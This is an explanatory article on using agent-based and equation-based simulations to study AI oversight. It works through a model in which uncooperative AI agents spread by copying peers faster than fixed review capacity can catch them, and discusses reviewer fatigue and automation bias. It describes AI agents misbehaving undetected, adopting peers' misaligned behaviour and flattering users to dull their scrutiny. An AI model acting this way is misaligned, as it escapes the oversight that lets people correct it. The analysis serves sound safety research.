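# Agent-based simulation of AI alignment failures: how the models are built and how far they predict

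## What agent-based simulation is and what it is asked about alignment

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many actors each follow stated rules and the overall result comes from their interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes the aim as observing community-wide patterns that arise from what individuals do. Researchers have studied epidemics, traffic jams and stock prices this way. Some now apply the method to artificial intelligence by writing rules for how AI systems and their supervisors behave, then running the simulation to see whether supervision keeps working. "Agent" here means any simulated actor, including AI systems, human reviewers and regulators.

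An AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers intend. Oversight is everything people or other AI systems do to notice and correct unwanted AI behaviour, from reading AI-written code to testing a new system before release. A failure mechanism is a proposed chain of causes that leads AI systems to act against their developers' intentions without anyone correcting them. In one such chain, AI systems write more code than reviewers can read, so reviewers miss some faults. Some of the faulty code goes into building the next AI system, and the reviewers then rely on that system to help them review.

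Writers use "misaligned" in many senses, which makes misalignment hard to count in a simulation. EleutherAI, an AI research group, prefers "uncooperative" for behaviour that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag. A modeller can count such behaviour, though the accuracy of the count depends on the accuracy of the audit.

### The parts of a model: Schelling's board

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out one of the earliest agent-based models by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked how far two groups could separate through individual choices alone.

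His agents were 138 counters of two kinds, stars and zeros. Their environment was a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, which left 70 squares empty. Each agent's state consisted of its fixed kind and its current position. The only rule of behaviour was that if fewer than half of an agent's neighbours, meaning the agents in the eight squares around it, were of its own kind, it moved to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. The schedule, or order of turns, ran across the board from a chosen starting point until the rule required no more moves. Only the starting positions were random. The measured output was the make-up of each agent's neighbourhood when the moving stopped.

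At the start, an average of 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars, and 43 agents were discontent. After Schelling moved the discontented agents, working from the centre of the board outwards, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours were stars, although no agent had demanded more than half. The proportions rose past that level because each move affects other agents. An agent that leaves takes a like neighbour away from those of its kind left behind, which can cause one of them to leave too, and its arrival makes its new surroundings more attractive to its own kind.

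When Schelling lowered the demand for like neighbours from one-half to about one-third, the ratio of like to unlike neighbours fell from more than four to one to less than 1.5 to one, which is only slight segregation. The order in which agents took turns also affected the result. The share of agents with no unlike neighbours rose from about 10% at the start to roughly 40% when Schelling worked from the centre outwards, and to two-thirds when he worked from the upper left corner of the same starting board. Both final boards look segregated, so the qualitative finding holds, but anyone using the exact percentage would have to justify the order of turns.

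### Why arguments about competing rates stall

Arguments about oversight tend to involve two opposing quantities that both grow. AI systems may get better at concealing misbehaviour while their developers get better at detecting it. AI output grows, but so does the capacity to review it, partly because AI systems help. As EleutherAI points out, more advanced AI will be better at both evading monitors and building them, but whether it helps build them depends on what happened earlier.

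*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contains a good example of such a dispute. It argues that training creates a feedback loop in which users prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical, developers train AI systems on users' approval, and the trained systems then produce more of what dulls users' judgement. The paper also responds to the opposing view that such training steadily improves alignment, so the need for vigilant oversight shrinks, and that users can in any case mark down answers that undermine their oversight. Both loops could operate at once. Which has the larger effect depends on how fast judgement decays and how fast training improves behaviour, and a verbal description of either loop doesn't specify those rates.

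A made-up case shows how much hangs on them. Suppose AI systems hand in 100 pieces of work a week and reviewers can check 200. Output grows by 5% a week and review capacity by 3%. Output overtakes capacity after *t* weeks, where

100 × 1.05^*t* = 200 × 1.03^*t*, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 36.

If capacity grows by 4% instead, the crossing comes after about 72 weeks, and if it grows by 6%, the crossing never comes. The sentence "AI output is growing, but reviewers are getting faster too" is true in all three cases, so two people could agree on it and still expect opposite outcomes. The formula also stops working once the rates depend on each other, for instance when reviewers' speed depends on tools whose quality depends on last month's reviewing. Somebody then has to work through the process step by step.

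Epstein, one of the founders of the field, argues in his lecture *Why Model?* (2008) that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. Writing the model down lets other people change an assumption and see what follows. EleutherAI's explainer *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* similarly argues that an explicit model turns a clash of intuitions into narrower disagreements about particular quantities, and shows whether those disagreements affect the outcome.

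The arithmetic above is useful because it reduces a disagreement about the future to whether a figure is 3% or 6%, which somebody might be able to measure. It can't resolve the objection that the model leaves out an important process, such as managers waiving review when there is a backlog.

### Three kinds of model, and the experiment

Some of the best-developed simulations of alignment failure are not strictly agent-based, and the differences affect what readers can conclude from them.

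**Agent-based models** simulate each actor individually. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, lists their typical features: the agents differ from one another, no central controller directs them, they occupy a defined space or network, they interact mostly with those near them, and they act on limited information. Such a model can therefore represent one overworked reviewer in an otherwise healthy team. Agents can do only what the modeller's rules allow, so a simulated reviewer without a rule for complaining to a manager will never complain. If the model involves chance, each run shows one of many possible histories, and the modeller has to run the simulation repeatedly to learn what is typical.

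**Average-level models**, often called mean-field models, use equations to track population shares or averages and contain no separate actors. *What is agent-based modeling?* explains that an agent-based model has a part for each individual unit, while an equation-based model may represent the units through their average properties. EleutherAI's own model, which divides AI work into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool, is an average-level model. Another is the second model in Schelling's paper, where people are either inside or outside a neighbourhood and respond to the ratio of the two groups in the whole neighbourhood, so their positions within it no longer matter.

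Equations of this sort run quickly, and it is easy to see what each term does. But they work with averages, so they miss the effects of uneven distribution. Suppose ten reviewers can each check 20 items a week, and 150 items arrive. The average load is 15 items per reviewer, which is within capacity. But if half the items go to the two reviewers everyone prefers, those two receive 75, check 40 and leave 35 unread, while the other eight receive 75 and could have checked 160. An average-level model could include a correction for this, but only if its author had anticipated the problem.

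In a **language-model simulation**, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) replaces written rules in choosing what each actor does. The modeller describes a role and a situation in words, and the language model replies with the actor's next action. Such actors can negotiate, make excuses or respond to events for which nobody wrote a rule. However, their choices can't be traced to a readable rule, as a counter's move can in Schelling's model. The choices depend on the language model's training, and a newer version may choose differently in the same situation. A language model also imitates a condition such as tiredness without being in it, so when it plays a tired reviewer, it produces what such a reviewer might plausibly do.

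An **experiment on a real AI model** measures the AI system itself. Researchers might give the system a task in which it could hide a mistake and count how often it does so. The result is evidence about that system in that setting. A simulation replaces the system with a rule, a share in an equation, or a language model playing a role. Simulations can cover a whole institution over years, which no laboratory test does. A language-model simulation is both an experiment on how particular language models behave in a staged society and a simulation of the real society it represents. Its findings may be solid evidence about those models but still only a guess about the real society.

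### What a model can be for

Epstein lists sixteen reasons to build a model other than prediction, including to explain, to guide data collection, to bracket outcomes within plausible ranges and to show where the main uncertainties lie. His standard example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but cannot be used to predict when and where the next one will strike. He also argues that a model can come before the data. Physicists looked for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed, and researchers might similarly use a model of oversight to decide which measurement to make first.

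Four purposes matter most for simulations of alignment, and each has its own standard of success.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | A clear case in which the idea works | Whether it works under other settings |
| Theory testing | A general claim about the rules survives deliberate attempts to break it | Whether the rules describe anything real |
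| Explanation | Plausible rules lead step by step to data already observed | Whether other rules would do so equally well |
| Prediction | The model repeatedly and usefully anticipates data its builder did not have | Why it succeeds |

Schelling's board shows that sharp segregation can arise even when nobody insists on living among a large majority of their own kind. Schelling himself said that his samples were too small for serious generalisation. Similarly, a simulation in which oversight collapses although every reviewer is honest and competent would disprove the claim that such reviewers are enough to keep oversight working, but it would not show how likely a collapse is.

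A model that succeeds at one purpose cannot be assumed to succeed at another, because each purpose involves different work. A modeller illustrating an idea may pick the settings that show it best, and those settings may be a rare special case. A modeller explaining a known history adjusts the model until it matches the data, and can fit the accidents of that history along with its causes. The model may then fail on new data, where the accidents are different, and only a test on data the modeller has not seen can reveal this.

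*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, used an equation model of the world economy to illustrate how delayed feedback could lead to a steep fall in population. The model included no price mechanism and no innovation. The text warned that the curves were not exact predictions, but readers widely took them as forecasts, and critics attacked them on that basis. The book was partly responsible for this, because it also described the model as developed enough to be useful to decision-makers without making clear how. Simulations of AI risk could easily be misread in the same way because they are written with policy in view.

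### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein makes the strongest claim for agent-based models as explanations: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means producing it from the interactions of agents who follow their own rules. Epstein holds that this is necessary for explaining the pattern but not sufficient. Rules that generate a pattern are a "candidate explanation", and possibly a weak one. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, although no fern grows that way.

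A simulation can thus show that a cause is sufficient to produce a result, but that cause may not be the one that actually produced it. In one variant of Schelling's model, the agents wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care about the other kind. The board ended up about as segregated as when everyone refused to be outnumbered, so an observer who saw only the final boards could not tell which wish had produced them. Schelling also set aside organised discrimination and separation by income, and acknowledged that on some grounds his own mechanism might rank third among the three. The notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

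Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, applies the objection to a much more detailed model. A team that included Epstein simulated the Ancestral Puebloan households of Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1300, using reconstructed rainfall and soil, and reproduced the main features of the population's rise and decline. Grüne-Yanoff argues that this fit does little to support the model's rules, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. The team itself got similar results when it replaced households with individuals of varying ages. He contrasts this with a car crash simulation, which does explain why a windscreen broke, because engineers have measured the car and ample evidence from outside the simulation supports the laws of mechanics it uses as rules. Support for the households' rules would have to come from direct observation,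 established theory or experiments, but the people died centuries ago and cannot be observed or tested.

He then argues that if experimenters could test the rules in every relevant social environment, the simulation would be unnecessary. That seems too strong. Schelling knew his agents' rule exactly, because he had written it, and still had to play the game out to discover the pattern. Experiments can show how individuals respond to the situations around them, but the collective result would still have to be worked out.

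Alignment falls somewhere between the car and the valley in how well a simulation's rules can be checked. Researchers can watch reviewers at work and test existing AI systems, so some rules in a simulation of oversight can have independent support. But many failure mechanisms depend on later generations of AI systems, which nobody can test yet. Grüne-Yanoff also objects that the simulated households keep the same rules from the first settlement of an empty valley to its abandonment, as though such changes made no difference to how people decide. An AI simulation makes the same assumption if it applies today's measured behaviour throughout a period that starts with humans doing most of the work of building AI and ends with AI systems doing nearly all of it.

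## Building a small simulation of oversight, step by step

A common worry about oversight is that uncooperative behaviour takes hold if AI agents multiply while review capacity stays fixed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy many AI agents together, calls this kind of failure "oversight saturation" and treats agents outpacing human review as a main cause. The claim is plausible, but it leaves open three questions that a modeller has to settle before a program can run: how many agents are too many, what "takes hold" means, and why uncooperative behaviour should spread rather than merely go unnoticed.

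### Turning the claim into rules

Suppose a company runs *N* AI agents. Each is either cooperative or uncooperative, and the model records nothing else about it. The uncooperative share, *q*, is the fraction of uncooperative agents at a given time. Time moves in steps, which could be working days.

In each step, reviewers inspect *K* agents chosen at random. An uncooperative agent misbehaves in each step with probability *p*, and if it misbehaves during an inspection, reviewers catch it with probability *d*. They reset any agent they catch to cooperative, perhaps by restarting it from a clean copy. They never mistake a cooperative agent for an uncooperative one.

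At each step, a cooperative agent can turn uncooperative by accident, which is called leakage and has probability λ. It can also turn uncooperative by copying its peers, with probability β*q*, where *q* is the fraction of agents that are uncooperative. If a tenth of the agents are uncooperative, the probability of copying is a tenth of β. The total probability of turning uncooperative is λ + β*q*.

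The original claim doesn't mention copying, so the copying term needs some support. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments in which social influence pushed populations of individually aligned AI agents into misaligned states, although each agent still passed standard safety tests when questioned alone. This supports including some form of copying, but it is less clear that the probability should rise in a straight line with *q*. In those experiments the agents stayed misaligned after outside manipulation stopped, and straight-line copying combined with steady removal cannot produce that kind of lock-in. However, *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fits epidemic equations to alarm spreading among language-model agents in a simulated evacuation, and finds that allowing for a critical mass does not improve the fit. Alarm is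 very different from misconduct, so the straight line is best treated as a simple starting choice.

The values below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of agents | 1,000, then 2,000 |
| *K* | Agents inspected per step | 200 |
| *p* | Chance that an uncooperative agent misbehaves in a step | 0.5 |
| *d* | Chance that reviewers catch misbehaviour in an agent they inspect | 0.8 |
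| λ | Leakage: chance per step that a cooperative agent turns by accident | 0.001 |
| β | Copying: multiplied by *q*, the chance per step that a cooperative agent copies its peers | 0.05 |
| *q* | Uncooperative share | Starts at 0 and then varies |
| *c* | Removal rate, *pdK*/*N* | 0.08, then 0.04 |

Observability, the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that monitoring notices, is *dK*/*N* in this model. It is 16% with 1,000 agents and 8% with 2,000.

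A list of parameters is not yet a full description, because it omits the order of events. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out a standard format that covers the entities in a model, their variables, the schedule, the starting values and the details of each process. They observe that modellers tend to describe the story in their heads instead of the code, and they offer a motto: "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." For the oversight model, the program does this:

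```
set N, K, p, d, lambda, beta and the number of steps
create N agents, all cooperative

repeat for each step:
    q = (number of uncooperative agents) / N
    inspected = K different agents drawn at random
    to_reset = empty list
    to_turn  = empty list

    for each agent:
        if the agent is uncooperative:
            with probability p, it misbehaves
            if it misbehaves and is in inspected:
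                with probability d, add it to to_reset
        otherwise:
            with probability lambda + beta*q, add it to to_turn

    make every agent in to_reset cooperative
    make every agent in to_turn uncooperative
    record the new uncooperative share
```

Every change in a step depends on the share at the start of that step, and all changes take effect together at the end. An agent that reviewers reset therefore cannot turn again until the next step.

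### The average change per step

These rules are simple enough to work out the average result without running the program. At the start of a step there are *N*(1 − *q*) cooperative agents, and each turns with probability λ + β*q*. There are *Nq* uncooperative agents. Reviewers inspect each of them with probability *K*/*N*, it misbehaves with probability *p*, and they catch the misbehaviour with probability *d*, so they remove *pdKq* agents on average. Dividing both flows by *N* gives the average change in the share:

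change in *q* = (1 − *q*)(λ + β*q*) − *cq*, where *c* = *pdK*/*N*.

This equation models the average behavior of agents under the same rules. The removal rate *c* is the chance that reviewers catch a given uncooperative agent in a given step.

With leakage set to zero, the change in *q* becomes *q*[β(1 − *q*) − *c*], which is close to *q*(β − *c*) when *q* is very small. A small uncooperative group therefore grows if β is above the threshold *c* and shrinks if it is below. An uncooperative agent lasts 1/*c* steps on average before reviewers catch it, and while such agents are rare it turns about β others uncooperative per step, or β/*c* in all. Above the threshold, each agent more than replaces itself, and the group grows until so few cooperative agents remain that copying only just keeps up with removal, which happens at *q* = 1 − *c*/β.

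Epidemiologists call the version without leakage the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model and use it for infections that leave no immunity. It is one of the foundations of predictive models of sexually transmitted infections, according to *Integrating stochasticity and network structure into an epidemic model*. Leakage corresponds to spontaneous infection. *Effective dimensional reduction of complex systems based on tensor networks* (2024) explains that a population that becomes entirely healthy stays healthy unless infection can arise spontaneously, in which case some infection persists in the steady state. Similarly, a company with any leakage in the oversight model will keep getting new uncooperative agents however well its reviewers perform.

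Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply similar reasoning to the working sessions of real AI agents. In their model, a session can go wrong spontaneously or by acting on an unsafe plan from another session. It recovers by correcting itself or through outside containment. They separate the rate at which sessions pass material to one another from the chance that the recipient adopts it, whereas β combines the two. They find the same kind of threshold, since a deviation can cascade widely only if each affected session leads to more than one other on average. They also say that the model's contact and recovery rates still have to be measured in instrumented clusters of agents, so we can't yet tell which side of the threshold a real deployment is on.

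In the ordinary SIS model, the infection level rises smoothly from zero as conditions pass the threshold. In *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics*, Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues (2015) found that it jumped suddenly when healthy people had to supply the resources for treating the sick. The oversight model avoids that complication because its reviewers inspect *K* agents per step whatever the value of *q*.

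### One thousand agents and two thousand

The share settles where the average change is zero. Rearranging gives β*q*² + (*c* + λ − β)*q* − λ = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is

*q* = [β − *c* − λ + √((β − *c* − λ)² + 4βλ)] / 2β.

With 1,000 agents, *c* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 / 1,000 = 0.08. Then β − *c* − λ = −0.031, the square root is 0.0341, and *q* is about 3.1%, or 31 agents. With 2,000 agents, *c* is 0.04, β − *c* − λ = 0.009, the square root is 0.0168, and *q* is about 26%, or 515 agents. The starting share does not affect either result, because on average the share rises when it is below the settled level and falls when it is above it.

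Doubling the number of agents has therefore multiplied the uncooperative share by more than eight. To see why, suppose that 10% of agents are uncooperative. The reviewers then remove an average of *pdKq* = 80 × 0.1 = 8 agents per step, whatever the value of *N*. In the company with 1,000 agents, each of the 900 cooperative agents becomes uncooperative with probability 0.006 per step. This adds an average of 5.4 uncooperative agents per step, so the uncooperative group shrinks. In the company with 2,000 agents, the 1,800 cooperative agents add an average of 10.8, so the group grows.

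Copying accounts for most of the difference. If β were zero, the share would settle at λ/(λ + *c*), and doubling *N* would roughly double it. The table gives the equation's solution for several company sizes.

| Agents | Removal rate *c* | Settled share with copying | Settled share without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 13% | 2.0% |
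| 2,000 | 0.04 | 26% | 2.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 61% | 4.8% |

With 1,000 agents, an uncooperative agent lasts 12.5 steps on average and turns 0.625 others. Each of those turns another 0.625, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.625), or about 2.7 uncooperative agents for each accidental one. Doubling *N* halves *c*, so each agent lasts 25 steps and turns 1.25 others. The sum then no longer converges, and only the shrinking supply of cooperative agents stops the growth. The threshold is 1,600 agents, where *c* = β. Without leakage, the settled share would be zero up to that point and 20% at 2,000 agents. With leakage, the share rises gradually and is already 13% at 1,600 agents.

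An early audit could easily find the larger company's problem only slightly worse than the smaller one's. If both start with no uncooperative agents, applying the equation repeatedly gives a share of 1.5% at the smaller company and 2.2% at the larger one after 20 steps. By then the smaller company is about halfway to its final level, while the larger one takes about 100 steps to get halfway to its final level of 26%.

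The results also depend a little on the schedule, as they did on Schelling's board. If the program reset the agents that reviewers had caught, recalculated *q*, and only then let cooperative agents turn, the share at the end of each step would be slightly lower. It would settle at 2.8% instead of 3.1% in one company and at 24% instead of 26% in the other, so the large difference between them would remain.

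### What separate agents add to the equation

The equation already gives the average, but one reason to run the program is to see how much the results vary by chance. With 1,000 agents and a share of 3.1%, reviewers remove about 2.5 agents per step on average, but in roughly one step in thirteen they would catch nobody, and in others they would catch five or six. These differences accumulate from step to step. The number of uncooperative agents has a mean of 31 and, by a standard approximation for small fluctuations, a standard deviation of about 8. A manager who counts 25 in one month and 38 in another may therefore be seeing only chance variation.

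The equation remains a good guide to the average over many runs. *An elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field equations* (Armbruster and Beck, 2015) covers a continuous-time version without leakage in which any agent can infect any other. It proves that over any fixed period the share in the random process converges to the equation's value as the population grows. It also shows that the equation never understates the expected share, because copying depends on *q*(1 − *q*), and a fluctuating share produces less copying on average than a steady share with the same mean. If the share is 0 half the time and 20% the other half, *q*(1 − *q*) averages 0.08, while at a steady 10% it is 0.09. The argument also holds with leakage, because the leakage term is linear in *q*.

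The equation is less reliable for small populations. With 50 agents and 10 inspections per step, *c* is still 0.08 and the equation still gives 3.1%, or about one and a half agents. Accidental leakage would occur about once every 20 steps. The company would therefore have periods with no uncooperative agents, interrupted by a leak and sometimes a few copies, so the average would describe few steps well. *Hamiltonian dynamics of the SIS epidemic model with stochastic fluctuations* gives an example with 50 individuals in which the average-level equation does not reproduce the simulated data.

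Chance can also decide whether an outbreak happens at all. If the company with 2,000 agents has no leakage and starts with a single uncooperative agent, the uncooperative share rises to 20% under the equation. When agents are simulated separately, the reviewers might catch that one agent before any other copies it. By the theory of branching processes, the chance that its line dies out early is about *c*/β, or 80%. In disease simulations, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, likewise found that some epidemics never take off, an outcome that a deterministic model cannot produce. If leakage is restored, the company doesn't stay free of uncooperative agents for long, because about two new ones appear per step by accident alone.

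The program also assumes that accidents happen independently. Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. If all the agents run on the same AI system, a faulty update might cause a hundred of them to fail in one day, with no more failures for months afterwards. The average leakage could be the same, but leakage would vary far more over time.

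Differences between agents can change the average share of agents that are uncooperative. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents misbehave with probability 0.9 per step when uncooperative, and the other half with probability 0.1. The average probability is still 0.5, so the original equation still gives 3.1%, but the share settles at 30%. This can be checked by hand. At 30%, each cooperative agent turns uncooperative with probability 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.016. Reviewers catch uncooperative agents in the first half at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, so removals balance new cases when 10% of that half is uncooperative. In the second half the rate is only 0.016, so removals balance new cases at 50%. The average of 10% and 50% is 30%.

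Reviewers catch the quiet agents after 62.5 steps on average and the frequent offenders after about seven. In the model, quiet agents can influence their peers throughout that time, however rarely they misbehave. Two linked equations could represent the two halves of the population, while in a simulation each agent can simply have its own value of *p*.

Variety among agents doesn't always make matters worse. Rahmandad and Sterman found that when individuals differ, a disease spreads faster at first because highly connected people pass it on quickly, but it reaches fewer people overall because those same people soon recover. Recovery in their model gives permanent immunity, whereas an agent that reviewers have reset can become misaligned again the next day.

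The uncooperative share also depends on who can copy whom. Suppose the 2,000 agents work in 200 teams of ten and copy only their teammates. In a team with *k* uncooperative members, each cooperative member becomes uncooperative with probability 0.001 + 0.005*k*, and reviewers catch each uncooperative member with probability 0.04. If only one agent changes state at a time, each team is a birth-and-death process, which is how *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (2024) models an epidemic with spontaneous infection. Solving this process for a team of ten gives a long-run uncooperative share of about 11%, compared with 26% when everyone can copy everyone. At any moment, about 58% of teams have no uncooperative members.

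Two things hold the share down. Uncooperative agents cluster in a few teams, where they have fewer cooperative colleagues left to influence. And once reviewers have cleared a team, it stays clear until the next accident, which takes about 100 steps on average. The company is large, but each team is small enough for chance to matter. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* likewise notes that a random model can depart substantially from the equation in small regional subpopulations and in the early phases of an epidemic, even when the whole population is large.

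Separate agents have drawbacks too. Rahmandad and Sterman note that they need more computing, which limits how many settings a modeller can try, and that they make it harder to trace a result back to its cause. Limited time may also force the modeller to leave out other processes. Rahmandad and Sterman also describe a dispute over how to respond to a smallpox attack. An equation model favoured mass vaccination, while some agent-based models favoured vaccinating only the contacts of infectious people. The disagreement seems to have come from the models' parameters rather than their type, because the equation model closely reproduced the results of one of the agent-based models when its builders gave it that model's parameters. Earlier work that Rahmandad and Sterman review found that, when identical agents all mix with one another, differences in average behaviour between the two types of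 model almost disappear once the population exceeds 100. A modeller of oversight could reasonably start with the equation and add separate agents if teams or individual differences seem likely to matter.

### Back to the original claim

Under these rules, the original claim is correct. If *K* stays fixed while *N* grows, the removal rate falls towards zero, and any leakage will eventually leave most agents uncooperative. The model also estimates the company size at which half the agents are uncooperative, which is about 3,100 agents if every agent can copy every other and 80,000 without copying. Whether a company planning to run 5,000 agents has a problem therefore depends largely on β.

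The exercise tests only whether the conclusion follows from the rules. It provides no evidence that AI agents copy one another at the assumed rate. If β were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the share at 2,000 agents would be 7.5% instead of 26%. The exercise also does not show that resetting an agent works, or that a company would leave *K* at 200 while its number of agents doubled. Quite different rules might produce the same 26%. The reviewers are perhaps the least realistic part of the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes people who come to over-trust automated output and who approve reflexively after repeated requests. The model's reviewers catch 80% of the misbehaviour in front of them every day, however long the simulation runs.

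## Modelling the overseers: tired reviewers and regulators with incentives

In the oversight model, reviewers never tire and never decide that inspecting isn't worth the effort. Some modellers instead make reviewers less reliable as their workload grows. Others include regulators who enforce safety standards only while doing so benefits them.

### A reviewer who tires

A common safeguard for AI agents is to have a person approve risky actions before the agent takes them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this arrangement for agents that write and run code. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. If the score is below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the guard escalates the action to a human reviewer, so a lower threshold means more escalation.

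Turan assembled 125 actions, mostly hard cases such as installing a software package or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The guard's scores come from running the guard on these actions, but the reviewer is a formula. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of actions reviewed so far:

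*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

For each threshold, Turan counts the dangerous actions that get through, either because the guard allows them without review or because the reviewer wrongly approves them. Escalating everything would let none through if the reviewer were perfect, but because the reviewer tires, the best policy is to escalate fewer actions.

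| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The danger let through falls and then rises as the escalation rate increases. The guard misses dangerous actions when too little is escalated, and the tired reviewer misses them when too much is. Turan states that this U shape follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

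The U-shape depends on the order of the queue as well as on fatigue. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 10 and the guard escalates 50 actions, 20 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the queue. The reviewer's average reliability is 67%, so they catch about 13 dangerous actions. If a more cautious guard escalates another 50 actions, only two of them dangerous, and mixes them in with the rest, average reliability over the 100 reviews falls to 44% and the reviewer catches fewer than 10 of the 22 dangerous actions. If the reviewer handled the original 50 first, they would catch almost 14, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Extra escalation does harm here only because harmless actions are reviewed before dangerous ones. A reviewer who took the actions with the highest risk scores first would never do worse with more escalation, but agents paused for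 approval can't easily wait for a whole day's queue to be sorted.

The exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, full escalation would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% at the three capacities. Turan's figures are somewhat higher, perhaps because dangerous actions tended to come late in the list. Turan calls the results lower bounds because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, but that holds only if real reviewers also tire at least as fast as the formula assumes.

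Which actions count as dangerous is also open to dispute, because the labels are one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

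Fatigue has a milder effect in the oversight model of the previous section. Suppose ten reviewers share its 200 daily inspections, and their 80% chance of catching misbehaviour declines along Turan's curve with a capacity of 10. With 2,000 agents, the uncooperative share settles at about 29% instead of 26%. If the company doubles the inspections without hiring anyone, each reviewer does 40 a day instead of 20, and the share falls to 6.4%, compared with 3.1% if reviewers didn't tire. Fatigue makes the extra inspections less effective, but they still reduce misbehaviour because reviewers choose agents at random, so the extra inspections are as likely as the original ones to involve a misbehaving agent.

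### A warm-up, then a decline

Turan's idea of a reviewer worn down by the system's own referrals comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies image classification in which a program decides whether an AI classifier or a human expert should label each image. Earlier methods of this kind treated the expert's accuracy as constant. The paper's method, FALCON, counts the images the expert has labelled in the session and uses the count to help decide who should label the next one.

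Their simulated expert's accuracy rises along a quadratic curve from a starting level to a peak, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. With one of their example settings, an expert who labels all 100 images in a session starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after five images, falls to 85% at about the 38th and ends near 70%. Images that the AI labels cause no fatigue. The expert does not recover during a session but starts the next one fresh.

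Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON by trial and error, rewarding correct labels while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. In their main comparison, on four image collections, it was more accurate than the earlier methods at every division of labour they tried. It also handled patterns of fatigue that were not in its training.

These results show that a system does better by allowing for fatigue if experts tire in roughly this way, but not whether experts do. Zhang and colleagues base the curve's shape on psychological research, but they draw its values from ranges they chose, and every expert in the tests is simulated. The chance of error depends on workload alone, so the simulated expert is as likely to mislabel an obvious image as a subtle one. If tired people mostly fail on hard cases, a system that sends them the hard cases would lose more from fatigue than FALCON's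 tests suggest.

The two formulas also differ on a reviewer's first few cases. Turan's reviewer starts at their best, whereas Zhang and colleagues' expert needs a few cases to warm up, so it would make sense to send that expert some easy ones before anything important.

### What research on real reviewers adds

Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. One case can't show how errors change with workload, but a broader literature suggests that people get worse at reviewing as they do more of it, and not only because they get tired.

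*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews this research, using the terms approval fatigue and automation bias for the reflexive approval and over-trust described earlier. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

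This position paper brings together other people's studies, and some of its evidence on coding agents comes from users' self-reports. It gives no curve that a modeller could use in place of Turan's formula. Turan suggests fitting such a curve to real reviewers and believes it would be the first for reviewing AI agents' actions.

However, the research suggests that a model should track more than the number of reviews done that day. Automation bias can affect even the first review, so starting reliability should be lower, at least when the AI presents its own recommendation. Loss of skill builds up over months, and a night's sleep doesn't reverse it. Approval fatigue may depend on what the earlier requests were like as well as how many there were. Turan's formula would treat two reviewers who had each handled 100 requests as equally tired, even if one had seen only harmless requests and learned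 to expect them, while the other had just caught a dangerous one and might look harder at the next.

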